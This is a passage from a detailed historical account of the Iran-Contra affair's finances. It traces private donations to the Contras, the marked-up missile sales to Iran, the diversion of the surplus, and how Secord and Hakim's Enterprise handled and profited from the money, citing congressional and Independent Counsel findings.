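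North met the richest prospective donors in private. In September 1985 Channell rented a plane to take him to Dallas for dinner with the oil heir Nelson Bunker Hunt. North went through a list of supplies costing about $5 million, about half of them lethal, explained that he could not ask for funds himself, and left the room. Channell testified that they had planned the exit beforehand. Hunt gave $237,500 and lent the same amount, but denied that Channell had spoken to him about weapons. Ellen Garwood, a widow who became one of the two largest donors, met North and Channell in North's office that August. She heard that the Contras needed a $75,000 light aircraft and wrote a check for that amount.

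Large donors could also meet the president. Channell and Miller hired David Fischer, a former special assistant to Reagan, who arranged private meetings and photographs in the Oval Office for at least seven of them. Investigators heard that Fischer got $50,000 for each meeting. He denied it, and the Office of Independent Counsel's *Private Fundraising* reports no evidence for the charge. He and an associate did, however, receive a retainer of $20,000 a month. How much Reagan understood is unclear. He later said he thought the donors had paid for political advertising, and in May 1986 he asked his advisers whether such groups could "do more than ads." Poindexter was certain that Reagan knew the donors were giving to the Contras.

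The foundation spent about $1 million of the money on television commercials, many of them in the districts of nearly thirty House members who seemed open to changing their votes on Contra aid. Another Channell group ran commercials against Representative Michael Barnes, a leading opponent of the aid who had questioned McFarlane about North's activities, and Barnes lost his Senate primary.

The two investigations give different impressions of how much reached the Contras, mainly because they start from different totals. The Independent Counsel found that the foundation took in $10,385,929 in 1985 and 1986, and classed $6,323,020 of it as money for the Contras. Of that, $3,306,882, or 52 percent, went where North directed:

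- $1,738,000 to the Enterprise
- $1,080,000 to Calero
- $488,882 to related activities

The committees treated almost all of the $10 million as raised for the Contra cause and counted only the $2.7 million, or 27 percent, that went to the Enterprise and Calero. The accounts agree closely on the sums paid out but differ on how much of the foundation's income donors had meant for the Contras. For instance, the committees credit Barbara Newington, one of the two largest donors, with $2,866,025, while the Independent Counsel credits her with $1,148,471, perhaps because he left out gifts for other purposes.

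The fundraisers received nearly $3 million of the money they raised, slightly more than went to Calero and the Enterprise. Miller, Gomez and their firm got about $1.7 million, Fischer and his associate $662,000, Channell $345,000 and Channell's deputy $270,000. Miller also spent more than $270,000 intended for the Contras on an Iranian con man who claimed to be a Saudi prince and promised them $14 million. The man later pleaded guilty to bank fraud.

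The criminal case concerned the foundation's tax exemption, which Channell had obtained by telling the Internal Revenue Service that the foundation would study the American political system. The exemption let donors deduct their gifts. A donor in the 50 percent tax bracket who gave $100,000 for weapons saved $50,000 in tax, so the public in effect paid half the cost of arms that Congress had refused to buy. Channell and Miller pleaded guilty, on April 29 and May 6, 1987, respectively, to conspiring to defraud the United States by using the foundation to raise money for military aid. Both named North as a co-conspirator, but a jury later acquitted him of the tax conspiracy.

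### When a gift becomes the government's money

Weinberger's argument in the Situation Room depended on American officials staying out of the spending. A citizen who sends his own money to a foreign rebel group is not spending government funds, so Boland II did not apply to him. The closest example in Channell's records is John Ramsey, a Texan who gave $20,000 to one of Calero's organizations in April 1985. Channell and Miller courted him over dinner, but no official was there, and the money went directly to the organization.

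For the aircraft that Garwood paid for, North identified the need and the price, and Channell collected the check. North testified that he could not recall ever asking an American citizen for money. He may never have asked outright, but the Independent Counsel concluded that he took part in a joint effort to solicit donations, since he had no other reason to brief wealthy donors.

Who controlled the spending matters more than who asked for the money. At first Calero decided how to use most of the Saudi money, though he consulted North about weapons. Some of it came back to the White House as traveler's checks from Calero, which North kept in his office safe with cash from Secord. North estimated that this fund totaled between $150,000 and $175,000, and he used it to pay other Contra leaders. In late June 1985 North told Calero that donors would no longer pay the Contras. New gifts would go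 to the Enterprise, which would buy the arms, and North told Miller where to send each sum that Channell raised. William O'Boyle, who had given money for two light aircraft, objected when he learned of this. He told The Washington Post that he had not given his money to Secord (*'One-Two Punch' for Contra Aid*).

From then on, a government officer was deciding how to spend the money on a government policy, so Weinberger's description was no longer accurate. The administration still had an argument, because the donors had meant the money for the Contras, it never entered the Treasury, and it had not come from selling public property, as the Energy Department's uranium money had. But the 1980 intelligence act forbade the CIA's director to accept gifts for operations, and Casey would clearly have broken it if he had done what North did with the checks.

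### What the donor states could expect

Smith had approved foreign money on the condition that the United States would not repay it. But the United States could return a favor without an explicit bargain. Secord, who had once run the Air Force's foreign military sales, said that "where there is a quid, there is a quo." McFarlane told the committees that every country sees a benefit in ingratiating itself with the United States.

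The clearest evidence that American officials sought to compensate countries for helping the Contras involves countries that gave help other than cash. Guatemala supplied false certificates naming itself as the buyer of nearly $8 million worth of munitions meant for the Contras. In March 1985 North proposed more American military aid for Guatemala and told McFarlane that the "real purpose" was to compensate the country for its help. He left this out of the memorandum he drafted for Shultz and Weinberger and justified the aid by Guatemala's needs. McFarlane testified that he had recommended the aid solely because of those needs.

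The United States made a more direct offer to Honduras, where most of the Contras had their camps. In February 1985 Reagan approved a plan to speed up economic, military and intelligence aid if Honduras let the bases stay and the weapons through. Bush had warned in June 1984 against promising anything in return, but in March 1985 he went to Honduras and signaled what the United States would be willing to do. When Reagan telephoned President Roberto Suazo in April to get a shipment of ammunition released, Suazo reminded him that a Honduran delegation would soon be in Washington to discuss a $15 million aid package. Aid of this kind came out of appropriations, so to the extent that it rewarded help for the Contras, the administration was using money Congress had voted for other purposes to support a program Congress had refused to fund.

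McFarlane described the Saudi money as a gift for which the Saudis expected nothing in return. But the Saudis now knew something that the president's staff was hiding from Congress, and they could have embarrassed Reagan by revealing it. Shultz, who was responsible for relations with Saudi Arabia, testified that he did not hear of the money until June 1986. For two years he had to judge Saudi requests without knowing that the kingdom had given $32 million as a favor to the president.

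## The arms sales to Iran and the diverted proceeds

By the middle of 1985 the Contras had spent most of the Saudi money, and over the next year North found a new source of funds in the sale of American missiles to Iran. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia had given the Contras his own money, but the missiles sent to Iran in 1986 belonged to the United States, so the government had a strong claim to the proceeds.

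### Why the United States sold arms to Iran

The United States banned arms sales to Iran after militants took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and kept the ban because Iran was at war with Iraq. Starting in December 1983, American diplomats also pressed other countries not to arm Iran. On June 18, 1985, Reagan declared that America would "never make concessions to terrorists."

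By then groups in Lebanon sympathetic to Iran had kidnapped seven Americans. One of them was William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut, whose capture especially concerned Casey. Reagan met hostages' families in late June and was frustrated a few days later when his advisers could not offer a way to free the hostages.

Some officials also had a strategic reason for dealing with Iran. An intelligence estimate of May 1985 warned that Soviet influence there might grow and suggested relaxing the limits on arms sales as one remedy. The National Security Council staff then drafted a policy that would have let allies sell Iran selected military equipment. Casey endorsed the draft, Shultz opposed it, and Weinberger wrote on his copy that it was "almost too absurd to comment on."

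Israel, which wanted its own ties to Iran, turned these concerns into a specific proposal. In July 1985 David Kimche, a senior official in its foreign ministry, told McFarlane that certain Iranians would use their influence to free the hostages and would expect military equipment in return. The Israelis' contact was Manucher Ghorbanifar, an exiled Iranian businessman, who asked for 100 American TOW antitank missiles. A year earlier the CIA had warned other agencies not to deal with him because he could not be trusted. According to the Office of Independent Counsel, by August 23 at the latest Reagan had agreed to let Israel sell American-made missiles to Iran and had promised to replace them.

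When the sales became public, Reagan denied trading arms for hostages and said he had wanted better relations with Iran. In a televised speech in March 1987 he conceded that the effort had deteriorated into such a trade, but that October he denied it again. His diary for December 1985 mentions moderate army leaders who might change Iran's government, but when he approved direct American sales on January 17, 1986, he described them in the diary as "our effort to get our 5 hostages out of Lebanon." The hostages were probably his main reason, and the hope of better relations with Iran made the sales easier for him to defend.

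### The shipments of 1985 and 1986

Israel made the 1985 sales from its own stocks, so neither the Enterprise nor the Pentagon received Iran's payments for those weapons. In 1986 the Enterprise collected Iran's payments and passed part of the money to the CIA, which paid the Defense Department.

| Date | Weapons | Paid to the Enterprise | Paid to the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20, 1985 | 96 TOWs to Iran | Nothing | Nothing |
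| September 14, 1985 | 408 TOWs to Iran | Nothing | Nothing |
| November 1985 | 18 HAWK antiaircraft missiles to Iran | $1 million from Israel for transport | Nothing |
| February 1986 | 1,000 TOWs to Iran | $10 million ($10,000 each) | $3.7 million ($3,469 each, plus handling) |
| May 1986 | 508 TOWs to Israel as replacements | $1.685 million | $6.5 million, including the HAWK parts |
| May and August 1986 | HAWK spare parts to Iran | $15 million | Included in the $6.5 million |
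| October 1986 | 500 TOWs to Iran | $3.6 million ($7,200 each) | $2.037 million |

The *Report to the Chairman, Senate and House Select Committees* (1987) states that the Defense Department transferred 2,008 TOWs to the CIA, which matches the total of the three missile orders of 1986. It also counts 3,976 HAWK parts. The Independent Counsel gives 240, probably because Iran's order listed 240 different items.

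The kidnappers released no hostages after the first 96 missiles arrived. Ghorbanifar claimed that the missiles had fallen into the wrong hands, and said that it would take 400 more to free a single hostage. McFarlane asked for Buckley, but Buckley had been dead for at least two months, and the kidnappers released Benjamin Weir, a clergyman, when the second load arrived.

Israel planned to send 80 HAWK missiles in November in exchange for all the remaining hostages. McFarlane told North to keep each of Israel's replacement orders under $14 million because he believed larger orders would have to be reported to Congress. An airline secretly owned by the CIA flew the first 18 missiles to Iran, which rejected them, and Israel canceled the rest. The Enterprise had spent only $127,700 of the $1 million Israel had advanced for the flights.

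The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair date the diversion of Iranian arms money to the Contras from North's order that the Enterprise keep the leftover sum for them. But the money had come from Israel, and because the Enterprise mixed it with other funds, the Independent Counsel could not trace it to any particular spending on the Contras. The 1986 sales involved American property and much more money.

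### The finding of January 1986

The CIA's part in the November flight required a presidential finding, but there was none. On December 5, 1985, ten days after the shipment, Reagan signed one that retroactively approved the CIA's role. It gave the release of the hostages as its purpose and did not mention better relations with Iran. Poindexter destroyed the finding a year later because, he testified, it would have embarrassed the president.

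On December 7 Shultz and Weinberger again told Reagan that they opposed the sales. Weinberger argued that sales through Israel would break the Arms Export Control Act, which required reports to Congress and let foreign governments transfer American weapons only to buyers the United States could supply directly. Reagan answered that he could explain to the public why he had broken a law, but not why he had let hostages die to obey one.

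The administration's lawyers found a way to avoid the Arms Export Control Act and stop using Israel as the seller. The Economy Act allows one government agency to sell to another at cost. The Pentagon could therefore sell missiles to the CIA, and the CIA could transfer them to Iran as an intelligence operation, which fell under the looser reporting rules of the National Security Act. The CIA's general counsel wrote on January 15, 1986, that the "key issue in this entire matter" was whether anyone would report it to Congress.

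Reagan signed the finding for direct sales two days later. It listed three purposes: a more moderate government in Iran, intelligence about Iranian intentions, and the release of the hostages together with an end to further terrorism. It also ordered that Congress not be told.

Attorney General Meese had advised Reagan that he could withhold notice from Congress. His predecessor, William French Smith, had approved the same route for arms transfers in 1981 but had said that the intelligence committees must be informed. Meese relied on the provision for operations that the president had not reported in advance, which he read as allowing the president to tell no member of Congress beforehand, not even the Gang of Eight. The Office of Independent Counsel's *President Reagan* suggests that the more natural reading still required the president to tell those eight in good time. But it concludes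 that Meese's view was not frivolous and that a president who followed it could hardly be prosecuted.

The same law still required notice "in a timely fashion" afterward. The administration later argued that notice would not be timely until the hostages were safe. By that reasoning, Reagan could have withheld notice for as long as anyone remained captive, and kidnappers in Lebanon seized more Americans in September 1986. He had withheld it for more than nine months when the sales became public.

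### How the sales produced a surplus

The first direct sale began with a meeting in London on January 22, 1986. Ghorbanifar offered $10,000 for each TOW missile, and North accepted. They agreed on 1,000 missiles for $10 million and another 3,000 for $30 million once the hostages were free. The next day North told Pentagon and CIA officials that Secord would receive only $6,000 a missile. He also told CIA officials that $6,000 was more than the government should charge, and the Pentagon later set its price at $3,469.

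The United States required payment before it shipped the weapons, but Iran would pay only after receiving them, so Ghorbanifar borrowed from Adnan Khashoggi, a Saudi financier, who charged a 20 percent commission. In February Khashoggi put $10 million into the Enterprise's main Swiss account, which belonged to a shell company called Lake Resources. The Enterprise sent $3.7 million of it to a CIA account to pay the Pentagon. After transport costs of about $716,000, it had $5.6 million left. If Iran had bought all 4,000 missiles on these terms, the surplus would have been roughly $22 million.

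The Pentagon recovered the price it had set, so nothing in its accounts looked wrong. *The Enterprise and Its Finances* notes that the CIA usually agrees on a private agent's fee in advance, but nobody had done so with Secord. Without an agreed fee, no official had to calculate what the Enterprise owed the government after each sale. North negotiated the price Iran paid and sought a low price from the Pentagon, and every dollar of difference added to the fund at his disposal.

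Israel had expected the markup on the February sale to pay to replace the missiles it had sent Iran in 1985. According to the Israelis, North told them the proceeds would not cover the cost. The replacements cost less than $1.8 million at the Pentagon's price, and the February surplus was three times that. Israel eventually paid $1.685 million for them itself.

The markup on the HAWK parts was larger still. The CIA charged $4.337 million for them, plus shipping. North and his assistant, Robert Earl, multiplied the CIA's prices by 3.7 and arrived at $15 million. Ghorbanifar added his commissions and charged Iran $24 million. In late May McFarlane flew to Tehran with one pallet of the parts, expecting the Iranians to free all the hostages. They offered to free two immediately and two more after delivery. McFarlane refused and left.

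In June Iran obtained a genuine American price list and complained that it had paid six times the proper price. The $24 million price was about five and a half times what the CIA had charged. North asked the CIA to forge a price list that would justify the higher prices, but its technical staff could not make a convincing one. The congressional committees found that he never considered a refund, although the Enterprise could easily have afforded one.

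Iran withheld much of the money it owed Ghorbanifar, so he repaid Khashoggi only about $8 million of the $15 million loan, not counting any commission. The Enterprise lost nothing because it had collected the whole price in advance. But the unpaid lenders now had a reason to expose the operation, and Ghorbanifar was telling people that his money had gone to the Contras.

After the kidnappers freed a second hostage, Lawrence Jenco, in July, Reagan approved delivery of the rest of Iran's order, which McFarlane had refused to deliver. In October a new group of Iranians, whom Hakim had helped to find, bought 500 TOWs without going through Ghorbanifar. The Enterprise still charged them $7,200 a missile.

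### The $16 million that belonged to the United States

The Independent Counsel's sum for 1986 includes the replacement missiles for Israel as well as the sales to Iran:

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Received by the Enterprise | 30.3 |
| Paid to the United States | −12.2 |
| The Enterprise's direct expenses | −2.1 |
| Remainder | 16.0 |

The surpluses from the individual sales add up to about $16.3 million, because the expenses recorded for the separate sales are slightly lower. The congressional committees calculated $16.1 million. Almost none of the surplus came from Israel, which paid roughly what the Pentagon charged for its missiles.

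These calculations establish how much money was left over. Ownership of that money depends on whether the Enterprise sold the missiles as a dealer or as an agent. A dealer who buys goods at the owner's asking price and resells them keeps the profit, while an agent who sells them for the owner must hand over the proceeds, less an agreed or reasonable fee.

The evidence that the Enterprise was an agent is strong. In his memorandum explaining the January finding to Reagan, North called the intermediary an agent of the CIA three times. The Enterprise risked no money of its own, since it received payment before it paid the CIA. It also could not decide what happened to the weapons. McFarlane turned back a plane carrying HAWK parts that the Enterprise had already paid for, and only Reagan could release them.

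Poindexter later claimed he had described Secord to the president as a private middleman. The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Operational Conspiracy* rejects this account because a note from the time records that Poindexter briefed Reagan from North's memorandum. Secord said he had merely moved money from one of his operations to another, which assumes that the money was his to move. Lake Resources, a shell company, eventually pleaded guilty to stealing government property. Its plea carries less weight than a verdict after a contested trial, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

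The Enterprise was acting as the government's agent, so the Miscellaneous Receipts Act required it to send the $16 million to the Treasury. Congress could then have decided whether to spend the money on the Contras or on anything else, but North and the Enterprise's owners made that choice instead.

### The diversion memo and the money that reached the Contras

North planned to use Iranian money for the Contras before the United States had sold Iran anything directly. On December 6, 1985, he told Israeli defense officials that he intended to use profits from future arms sales in Nicaragua. He later credited the idea to Ghorbanifar and Amiram Nir, an Israeli counterterrorism official. Poindexter approved the plan and testified that it carried out the president's policy, in place since 1984, of supporting the Contras with money that Congress had not appropriated.

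The main written evidence of the diversion is a memorandum on the HAWK parts that North prepared for Poindexter on April 5 or 6, 1986. Justice Department officials found it that November. In it, North proposed giving the Contras $12 million from the arms sales. The sales in May, including replacements for Israel, left a surplus of only about $9.2 million, so North would have needed part of the February money to reach that amount. On May 16, just after the payment for the parts arrived, he told Poindexter that the Contras' support organization had more than $6 million ready to spend.

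Much less than $12 million reached the Contras. The congressional committees put the amount at about $3.8 million, less than a quarter of the surplus. The Independent Counsel reached a similar figure by a different method. The Enterprise kept gifts and arms money in the same accounts, so his investigators could not follow individual dollars. They took the $6.7 million that the Enterprise had spent on the Contras after the February sale and subtracted the $3.1 million that donors had given for that purpose. The remaining $3.6 million must have come from the arms sales.

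That figure was the minimum he could prove in court. It excluded a $200,000 jet bought for Contra-related travel, $500,000 paid to an arms dealer who was unavailable to testify, and about $535,000 for a ship that the Enterprise also used for other work. *The Enterprise and Its Finances* concludes that the true amount was probably at least $4.7 million, or $1.1 million more.

On either estimate, the Contras received more from the diversion than from Channell's donors, but the amount was only a small fraction of the $32 million that Saudi Arabia gave them. Most of the surplus stayed with the Enterprise, and North and Poindexter both testified that they had not known this.

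The diversion may have influenced policy toward Iran more than it influenced the war in Nicaragua. North had come to doubt that the sales would free all the hostages, but he considered money for the Contras "an attractive incentive" to continue. He and Poindexter kept recommending sales even as Iran repeatedly broke its promises. If Reagan and his cabinet did not know about this motive, as they maintained, they could not take it into account. By early November 1986 the sales had freed three hostages, but kidnappers had taken at least two more Americans.

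### What Reagan knew

Reagan approved the arms sales. He signed the January finding, and in July Poindexter recorded Reagan's consent to the delivery of the remaining HAWK parts. Whether Reagan also knew that the profits were going to the Contras is disputed.

In sworn written answers to a grand jury in November 1987, President Reagan said he had first heard of the diversion from Meese on November 24, 1986, and had not known that the sales would make a profit. Meese and Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, testified that the president seemed shocked by the news.

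Poindexter's testimony supported Reagan's denial. He told the congressional committees that he had kept the diversion from the president to give him "deniability," so that if the story came out, Reagan could truthfully say he had not known. Poindexter believed Reagan would have approved the diversion if asked, but Reagan said he would not have.

North had assumed that Reagan approved the diversion. He testified that he had sent Poindexter five or six memoranda seeking the president's consent. Poindexter did not remember receiving any, and investigators found only one, from April. North said Poindexter told him on November 21, 1986, that Reagan had never known.

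Walsh found no direct evidence that Reagan knew of the diversion, but he was not convinced that Reagan was unaware of it. His office doubted that Reagan would have tolerated Iran's repeated "affronts" during 1986 unless he knew that the sales were producing money for the Contras. This argument is weak, because concern for the hostages could explain his persistence. He approved direct sales in January 1986 even though two earlier exchanges had been disappointing and another had failed, and the sales had by then produced nothing for the Contras except the unspent transport money.

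There is better reason to think he knew the Contras were getting money from somewhere. He received regular briefings on them, and he knew that the Saudi contributions had run out while their army kept growing. But he also knew that private Americans were giving money, so the growth need not have made him suspect the arms sales.

The evidence that might have settled whether Reagan knew about the diversion is missing or unreliable. North shredded documents, and Poindexter tried to erase their computer messages. Poindexter was the only living witness who could have testified directly that Reagan knew, and he may have wanted to protect the president. North told the committees that Casey had proposed a "fall guy" plan, in which North and, if necessary, Poindexter would take the blame. The committees admitted that they could not rule out that the two men's testimony was part of this plan.

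Earl testified that after Reagan telephoned North on November 25, North said Reagan had told him it was important for the president not to know. North said that Earl had misheard him and that Reagan's words were "I just didn't know."

Reagan's memory was poor. He told the Tower Commission, a board he had appointed to review the National Security Council, that he had approved Israel's first shipment in advance, then that he had not, and finally that he could not remember. But he never changed his account of the diversion, and no witness or document directly contradicted it.

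Walsh concluded that he could not prove that Reagan knew of the diversion or committed any crime. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* still holds him responsible for creating the conditions for the diversion, because he ordered his staff to sustain the Contras and disregarded laws restricting his actions abroad.

If Poindexter told the truth, he decided as an unelected adviser to spend millions of dollars of public money on a war without asking Congress or the president. Reagan's private consent would not have made the diversion lawful. The CIA's general counsel had told North that a finding must list every purpose of an operation, and the January finding did not mention the Contras.

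## The Enterprise: how a private network paid for its own operations

The Enterprise kept most of the surplus from the missile sales, along with donors' gifts and the profits on weapons sold to the Contras. By the summer of 1986 it had bought planes, a freighter and land for a runway, and it still had millions of dollars in Switzerland. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair found that almost all of its income depended on the US government, although North described it as self-financing. About 65 percent of the income came from arms sales to Iran and the related payments from Israel. Another 24 percent came from Calero, who bought weapons mainly with Saudi money, and 8 percent came from gifts that North had steered to the Enterprise.

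### Who ran it and who owned it

Secord retired from the Air Force in 1983, while the Justice Department was investigating his dealings with a former CIA officer, a case it later closed without charges. He then became an equal partner of Hakim, an Iranian-born American who had sold equipment to the shah's armed forces. Their company, Stanford Technology Trading Group International, hoped to sell security systems to foreign governments. After North recruited Secord in 1984, work involving the Contras, and later Iran, made up a growing share of its business.

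The participants disagreed about what the Enterprise was. North called it a private commercial organization. Secord said he "exercised overall control" but relied on North's support. Hakim considered it both a covert organization under North's command and a business he partly owned. He told the committees that whoever designed it could "have their cake and eat it too," because it was private only when they wanted it to be.

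In practice North had the powers of a chief executive. According to the Office of Independent Counsel, he approved the purchase of a $250,000 aircraft in August 1986, ordered more than $200,000 worth of spare parts, and often spoke daily with the managers of the supply flights. The first of these managers, retired Air Force officer Richard Gadd, expected to own the planes himself. *Iran-Contra Affair* records his claim that Secord had promised them to a Panamanian company set up for him. North settled the dispute in Secord's favor. But North had no legal title to the planes or the money, and Hakim controlled the bank accounts.

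### The Geneva accounts

Hakim's money manager was Willard Zucker, an American tax lawyer in Geneva who had once worked for the Internal Revenue Service. Zucker owned Compagnie de Services Fiduciaires, a Swiss fiduciary company, which combined work that Americans would divide among a banker, a lawyer and an accountant. He set up shell companies in Panama and Liberia, opened Swiss accounts in their names and kept the books. Hakim or Secord could move money by telephoning him, without leaving a paper trail to either of them. If they needed cash in the United States, Zucker could have an associate there deliver it and repay the associate from abroad.

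In February 1986 Hakim had a chart drawn of the companies, grouped by function. It later turned up in North's safe. Lake Resources collected money from outside and could pass it to Albon Values, the treasury company for Central America. Albon Values then paid Toyco to buy weapons ("toys") or Udall Research to run the planes. The chart also included treasury companies for the Middle East and Africa. If one company attracted attention, Hakim could replace it with another.

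Lake Resources replaced an earlier account, Energy Resources, in July and August 1985. From then on, the Enterprise pooled nearly all its receipts in Lake Resources, whether they came from American donors, Taiwan, Israel or Iran. Pooling hid the source of each payment and let the partners draw what they claimed were profits on a sale from money unrelated to it.

### What the Contras lost in the summer of 1985

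Until the summer of 1985, the Enterprise brokered arms for Calero but owned no aircraft and ran no operations of its own. Calero received the Saudi gifts, ordered weapons and paid Secord a total of $11.3 million between December 1984 and July 1985. Calero held the money, so he could in principle have bought from another dealer.

When North redirected the gifts to the Enterprise in late June, he told Calero and Enrique Bermúdez, the Contras' military commander, that they would no longer choose their weapons or their supplier. Secord's network would buy and deliver the arms, which gave it what *The Enterprise and Its Finances* describes as a corner on the Contra arms market.

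The change had a practical justification, because buying rifles abroad did not get them to fighters inside Nicaragua, who needed supplies dropped from the air. After a poor start, the flights delivered thousands of pounds of arms in 1986. But the Contras could no longer withhold payment when the service was bad. In April 1986, at Ilopango air base in El Salvador, Contra leaders complained to North and Secord about the quality of the planes and asked for money to buy their own. North replied that donors had given the planes and that no money was available for other planes. At the end of that month, the Enterprise had about $4.5 million in cash and reserves.

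### The planes, the runway and the ship

The committees counted two C-123 cargo planes, two smaller Caribou transports and three light Maule aircraft. *The Enterprise and Its Finances* puts the number of Maules at four. By mid-1986 the supply operation had more than twenty full-time employees, who together earned over $60,000 a month. They flew from Ilopango, where the Enterprise kept a warehouse, and lived in four rented houses in the city. The crews also used an air base at Aguacate in Honduras.

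The Enterprise built an airstrip at Santa Elena in Costa Rica for refueling and emergency landings. It put $125,000 down on the land, took on a $4,875,000 mortgage, and paid a contractor $192,233 to build the airstrip. Public employees also contributed work that never appeared in the network's costs. The American ambassador, Lewis Tambs, and the CIA's station chief, Joseph Fernandez, used their positions to win support for the airstrip from senior Costa Rican officials. North also got encryption devices for the network from the National Security Agency.

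The freighter *Erria* did much less for the Contras. Hakim bought it in April 1986 for $312,000 from its Danish captain, Arne Herup, and kept him on. Hakim and his associate Thomas Clines, a former CIA officer, told Herup that they worked for the CIA and would give the ship back when the project ended. In May Herup set out to collect equipment for a covert operation, but his new employers sent him instead to wait off Lebanon for hostages who never came. Later in the year he picked up 600 well-used rifles in Israel and waited six weeks in the Gulf of Oman for two Soviet tanks that Iranians had promised North but that never arrived. The Enterprise spent $743,409 on the ship, including its purchase.

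### Where $47.6 million went

The two investigations worked from Zucker's ledgers and bank records, and their totals nearly match.

| Millions of dollars | Independent Counsel | Congressional committees |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Paid to the CIA for weapons for Iran and Israel | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Spent on the Contras | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| Frozen in Swiss accounts | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Remainder | 10.0 | 11.4 |

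They probably differ on Contra spending in part because the committees listed separately a cargo of arms that the Enterprise bought for the Contras but never delivered. The committees' figures also make it possible to break down the remainder:

| Use of the remaining money | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Transport and other costs of the Iran operation | 3.0 |
| Arms cargo that never reached the Contras | 2.2 |
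| The *Erria*, radios and hostage work | 0.9 |
| Other spending | 1.0 |
| Partners' withdrawals, less investment income | 4.4 |
| Total, before rounding | 11.4 |

The Enterprise spent $100,000 on radios for a political party in a foreign country. It also paid $30,150 in expenses for two Drug Enforcement Administration agents who were trying to ransom American hostages in Lebanon with money from the Texas businessman Ross Perot.

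The ledgers give no specific purpose for about $902,000 of the spending. That sum includes $260,000 in cash from May 1986 and $310,000 withdrawn in July, both marked only as "in transit."

### Mark-ups and the partners' pay

Secord and Hakim set their own profit on each arms shipment to the Contras. Secord said the mark-up was 20 percent. The committees calculated an average of 38 percent over the cost of the weapons, with large differences between shipments:

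| Shipment | Cost of arms | Commissions | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases I to III, early to mid-1985 | $6,491,159 | $2,446,493 | 38% |
| Phase IV, December 1985 | $2,044,258 | $252,000 | 12% |
| Phase V, 1986 | $222,003 | $345,000 | 155% |
| Phase VI, 1986 | $229,279 | $229,303 | 100% |
| Phase VII, 1986 | $413,158 | $301,168 | 73% |
| Undelivered cargo, summer 1986 | $2,227,001 | $861,327 | 39% |

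The mark-up was lowest on the last weapons that Calero bought with money from his own account. Commissions were far higher relative to cost in the spring of 1986, when the Enterprise bought the weapons with its pooled funds. The 155 percent figure is probably misleading, however, because it seems to include $330,000 that Secord and Hakim paid themselves in February without any arms shipment. *The Enterprise and Its Finances* attributes $550,471 in profits to the three spring shipments, which is still about 64 percent of their cost.

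The Enterprise ended January with only $394,166 in cash. The two men took most of it in the February payment, apparently because they knew much more was coming. The first $10 million for the missiles to Iran began to arrive hours later.

They also hid the mark-ups from the Contras. Their main supplier was Defex, a Portuguese arms company. In July 1985 Zucker created an unrelated Liberian company called Defex S.A. In a memo to his assistant, he warned that the real Defex might approach the Contras directly and offer similar goods "at significantly lower prices." If the Enterprise sent its commissions to the Liberian company, its own records would suggest that it had spent nearly everything it received on arms and transport. More than $3 million passed through the Liberian company's account over the next year.

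The Independent Counsel counted $4.579 million in profit distributions from the Contra arms sales between April 1985 and September 1986, slightly more than the $4.4 million the congressional committees found. Secord and Hakim each received $1,557,377. Most of the rest went to Clines and to two middlemen who shared the profit on the first sale.

The Enterprise paid its last distribution on an arms sale that lost money. In July 1986 the *Erria* loaded 380 tons of arms in Poland and Portugal and headed for Central America. Near Bermuda, Herup received orders to stop and then to turn back. The committees linked the change to Congress's progress toward lifting the ban on military aid, while the Independent Counsel concluded that the Enterprise apparently wanted the ship for an operation with Israel involving Iran. The arms went to a dealer, who sold them to the CIA. Agency officials said they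 did not learn until January 1987 who had owned the cargo.

The Enterprise received $1.2 million for a cargo that had cost $3.1 million according to the Independent Counsel, or $2.2 million according to the committees. Although the sale lost money, Secord, Hakim and Clines divided $861,327 in "profits." They split nine-tenths of it equally among themselves and put the rest in a business account. The money came from the Enterprise's pooled funds, which belonged to the United States or were meant for the Contras.

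The owners took more than arms commissions. Secord and Hakim each put $520,000 into ventures that included an arms factory and timberland, and they apparently lost much of it. The committees traced payments for a Porsche, a private plane and a stay at a health farm to Korel Assets, the account that held Secord's share of the profits. Secord testified that he had not known the account was his, and he described the car money as a loan from Hakim, which Hakim denied.

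The Enterprise also spent money on North, though much less. It paid about $16,000 for a security system at his house after he reported harassment and a terrorist threat. Hakim set aside another $200,000 in an account called "Button," which he said was for North's family if North died. Hakim also had Zucker look for a way to pay North's wife through a job with a real estate developer. The committees found no evidence that any of this money reached the family.

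### Casey's reported plan

North testified that as early as 1984 Casey was thinking of an overseas entity that would do more than supply the Contras. It would be "self-financing, independent of appropriated monies" and able to carry out operations like the CIA's, and the government could "reach out and grab" it at a moment's notice. Once Congress resumed aid to the Contras, the entity could move on to other work, in some cases with friendly foreign intelligence services.

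The records support North's account of what the network was becoming. Hakim's chart had a place for reserves, and between March and June 1986 the Enterprise moved $4.2 million into them. The ship and the radios had little to do with the Contras. North told the committees he had asked that some of the reserves go toward recovering military equipment, producing propaganda and influencing politics in other countries. Poindexter testified that such an organization appealed to him, provided it had proper approval and ran on money Congress had not appropriated. This one lacked proper approval because no finding covered it.

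The evidence that Casey planned it is weaker. The committees concluded that there were strong reasons to believe he was involved, citing his suggestion of Secord and his closeness to North, which several witnesses described. But the direct evidence came almost entirely from North, and in November 1986, while Casey was alive, North had given the attorney general a different account of whether Casey knew about the diversion.

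Some of the surviving evidence also counts against the idea that Casey supervised the plan. On May 15, 1986, Poindexter told North to discuss his operational role with nobody else, "including Casey." In October, when a businessman mentioned Lake Resources, Casey said he believed the account was Israeli. Neither incident clears him, because Poindexter's order implies that North had been talking to Casey, and Casey may have been pretending not to know about the account. Casey probably encouraged the project, but North's testimony does not establish that he designed it or knew how the money moved.

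The reserves were also less dedicated to public purposes than North's description suggests, since they could serve the owners' plans to get rich as well as his plans for covert operations. Hakim said that $2 million of the $4.2 million was for people connected with the new group of Iranians. He would invest it for them in a joint venture if relations with Iran improved, and use it for bribes if they did not. He and Secord hoped eventually for a 3 percent share of an Iranian arms market that he put at $15 billion a year.

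The Enterprise also could not have sustained itself for long. It had spent about $5.9 million on air supply in little more than a year. At that rate, the $5.6 million left in its companies and reserves would have paid for roughly another year of flights, but not for any weapons to drop. To continue after that, it would have needed more gifts or more government property to sell.

### The attempts to sell the network to the CIA

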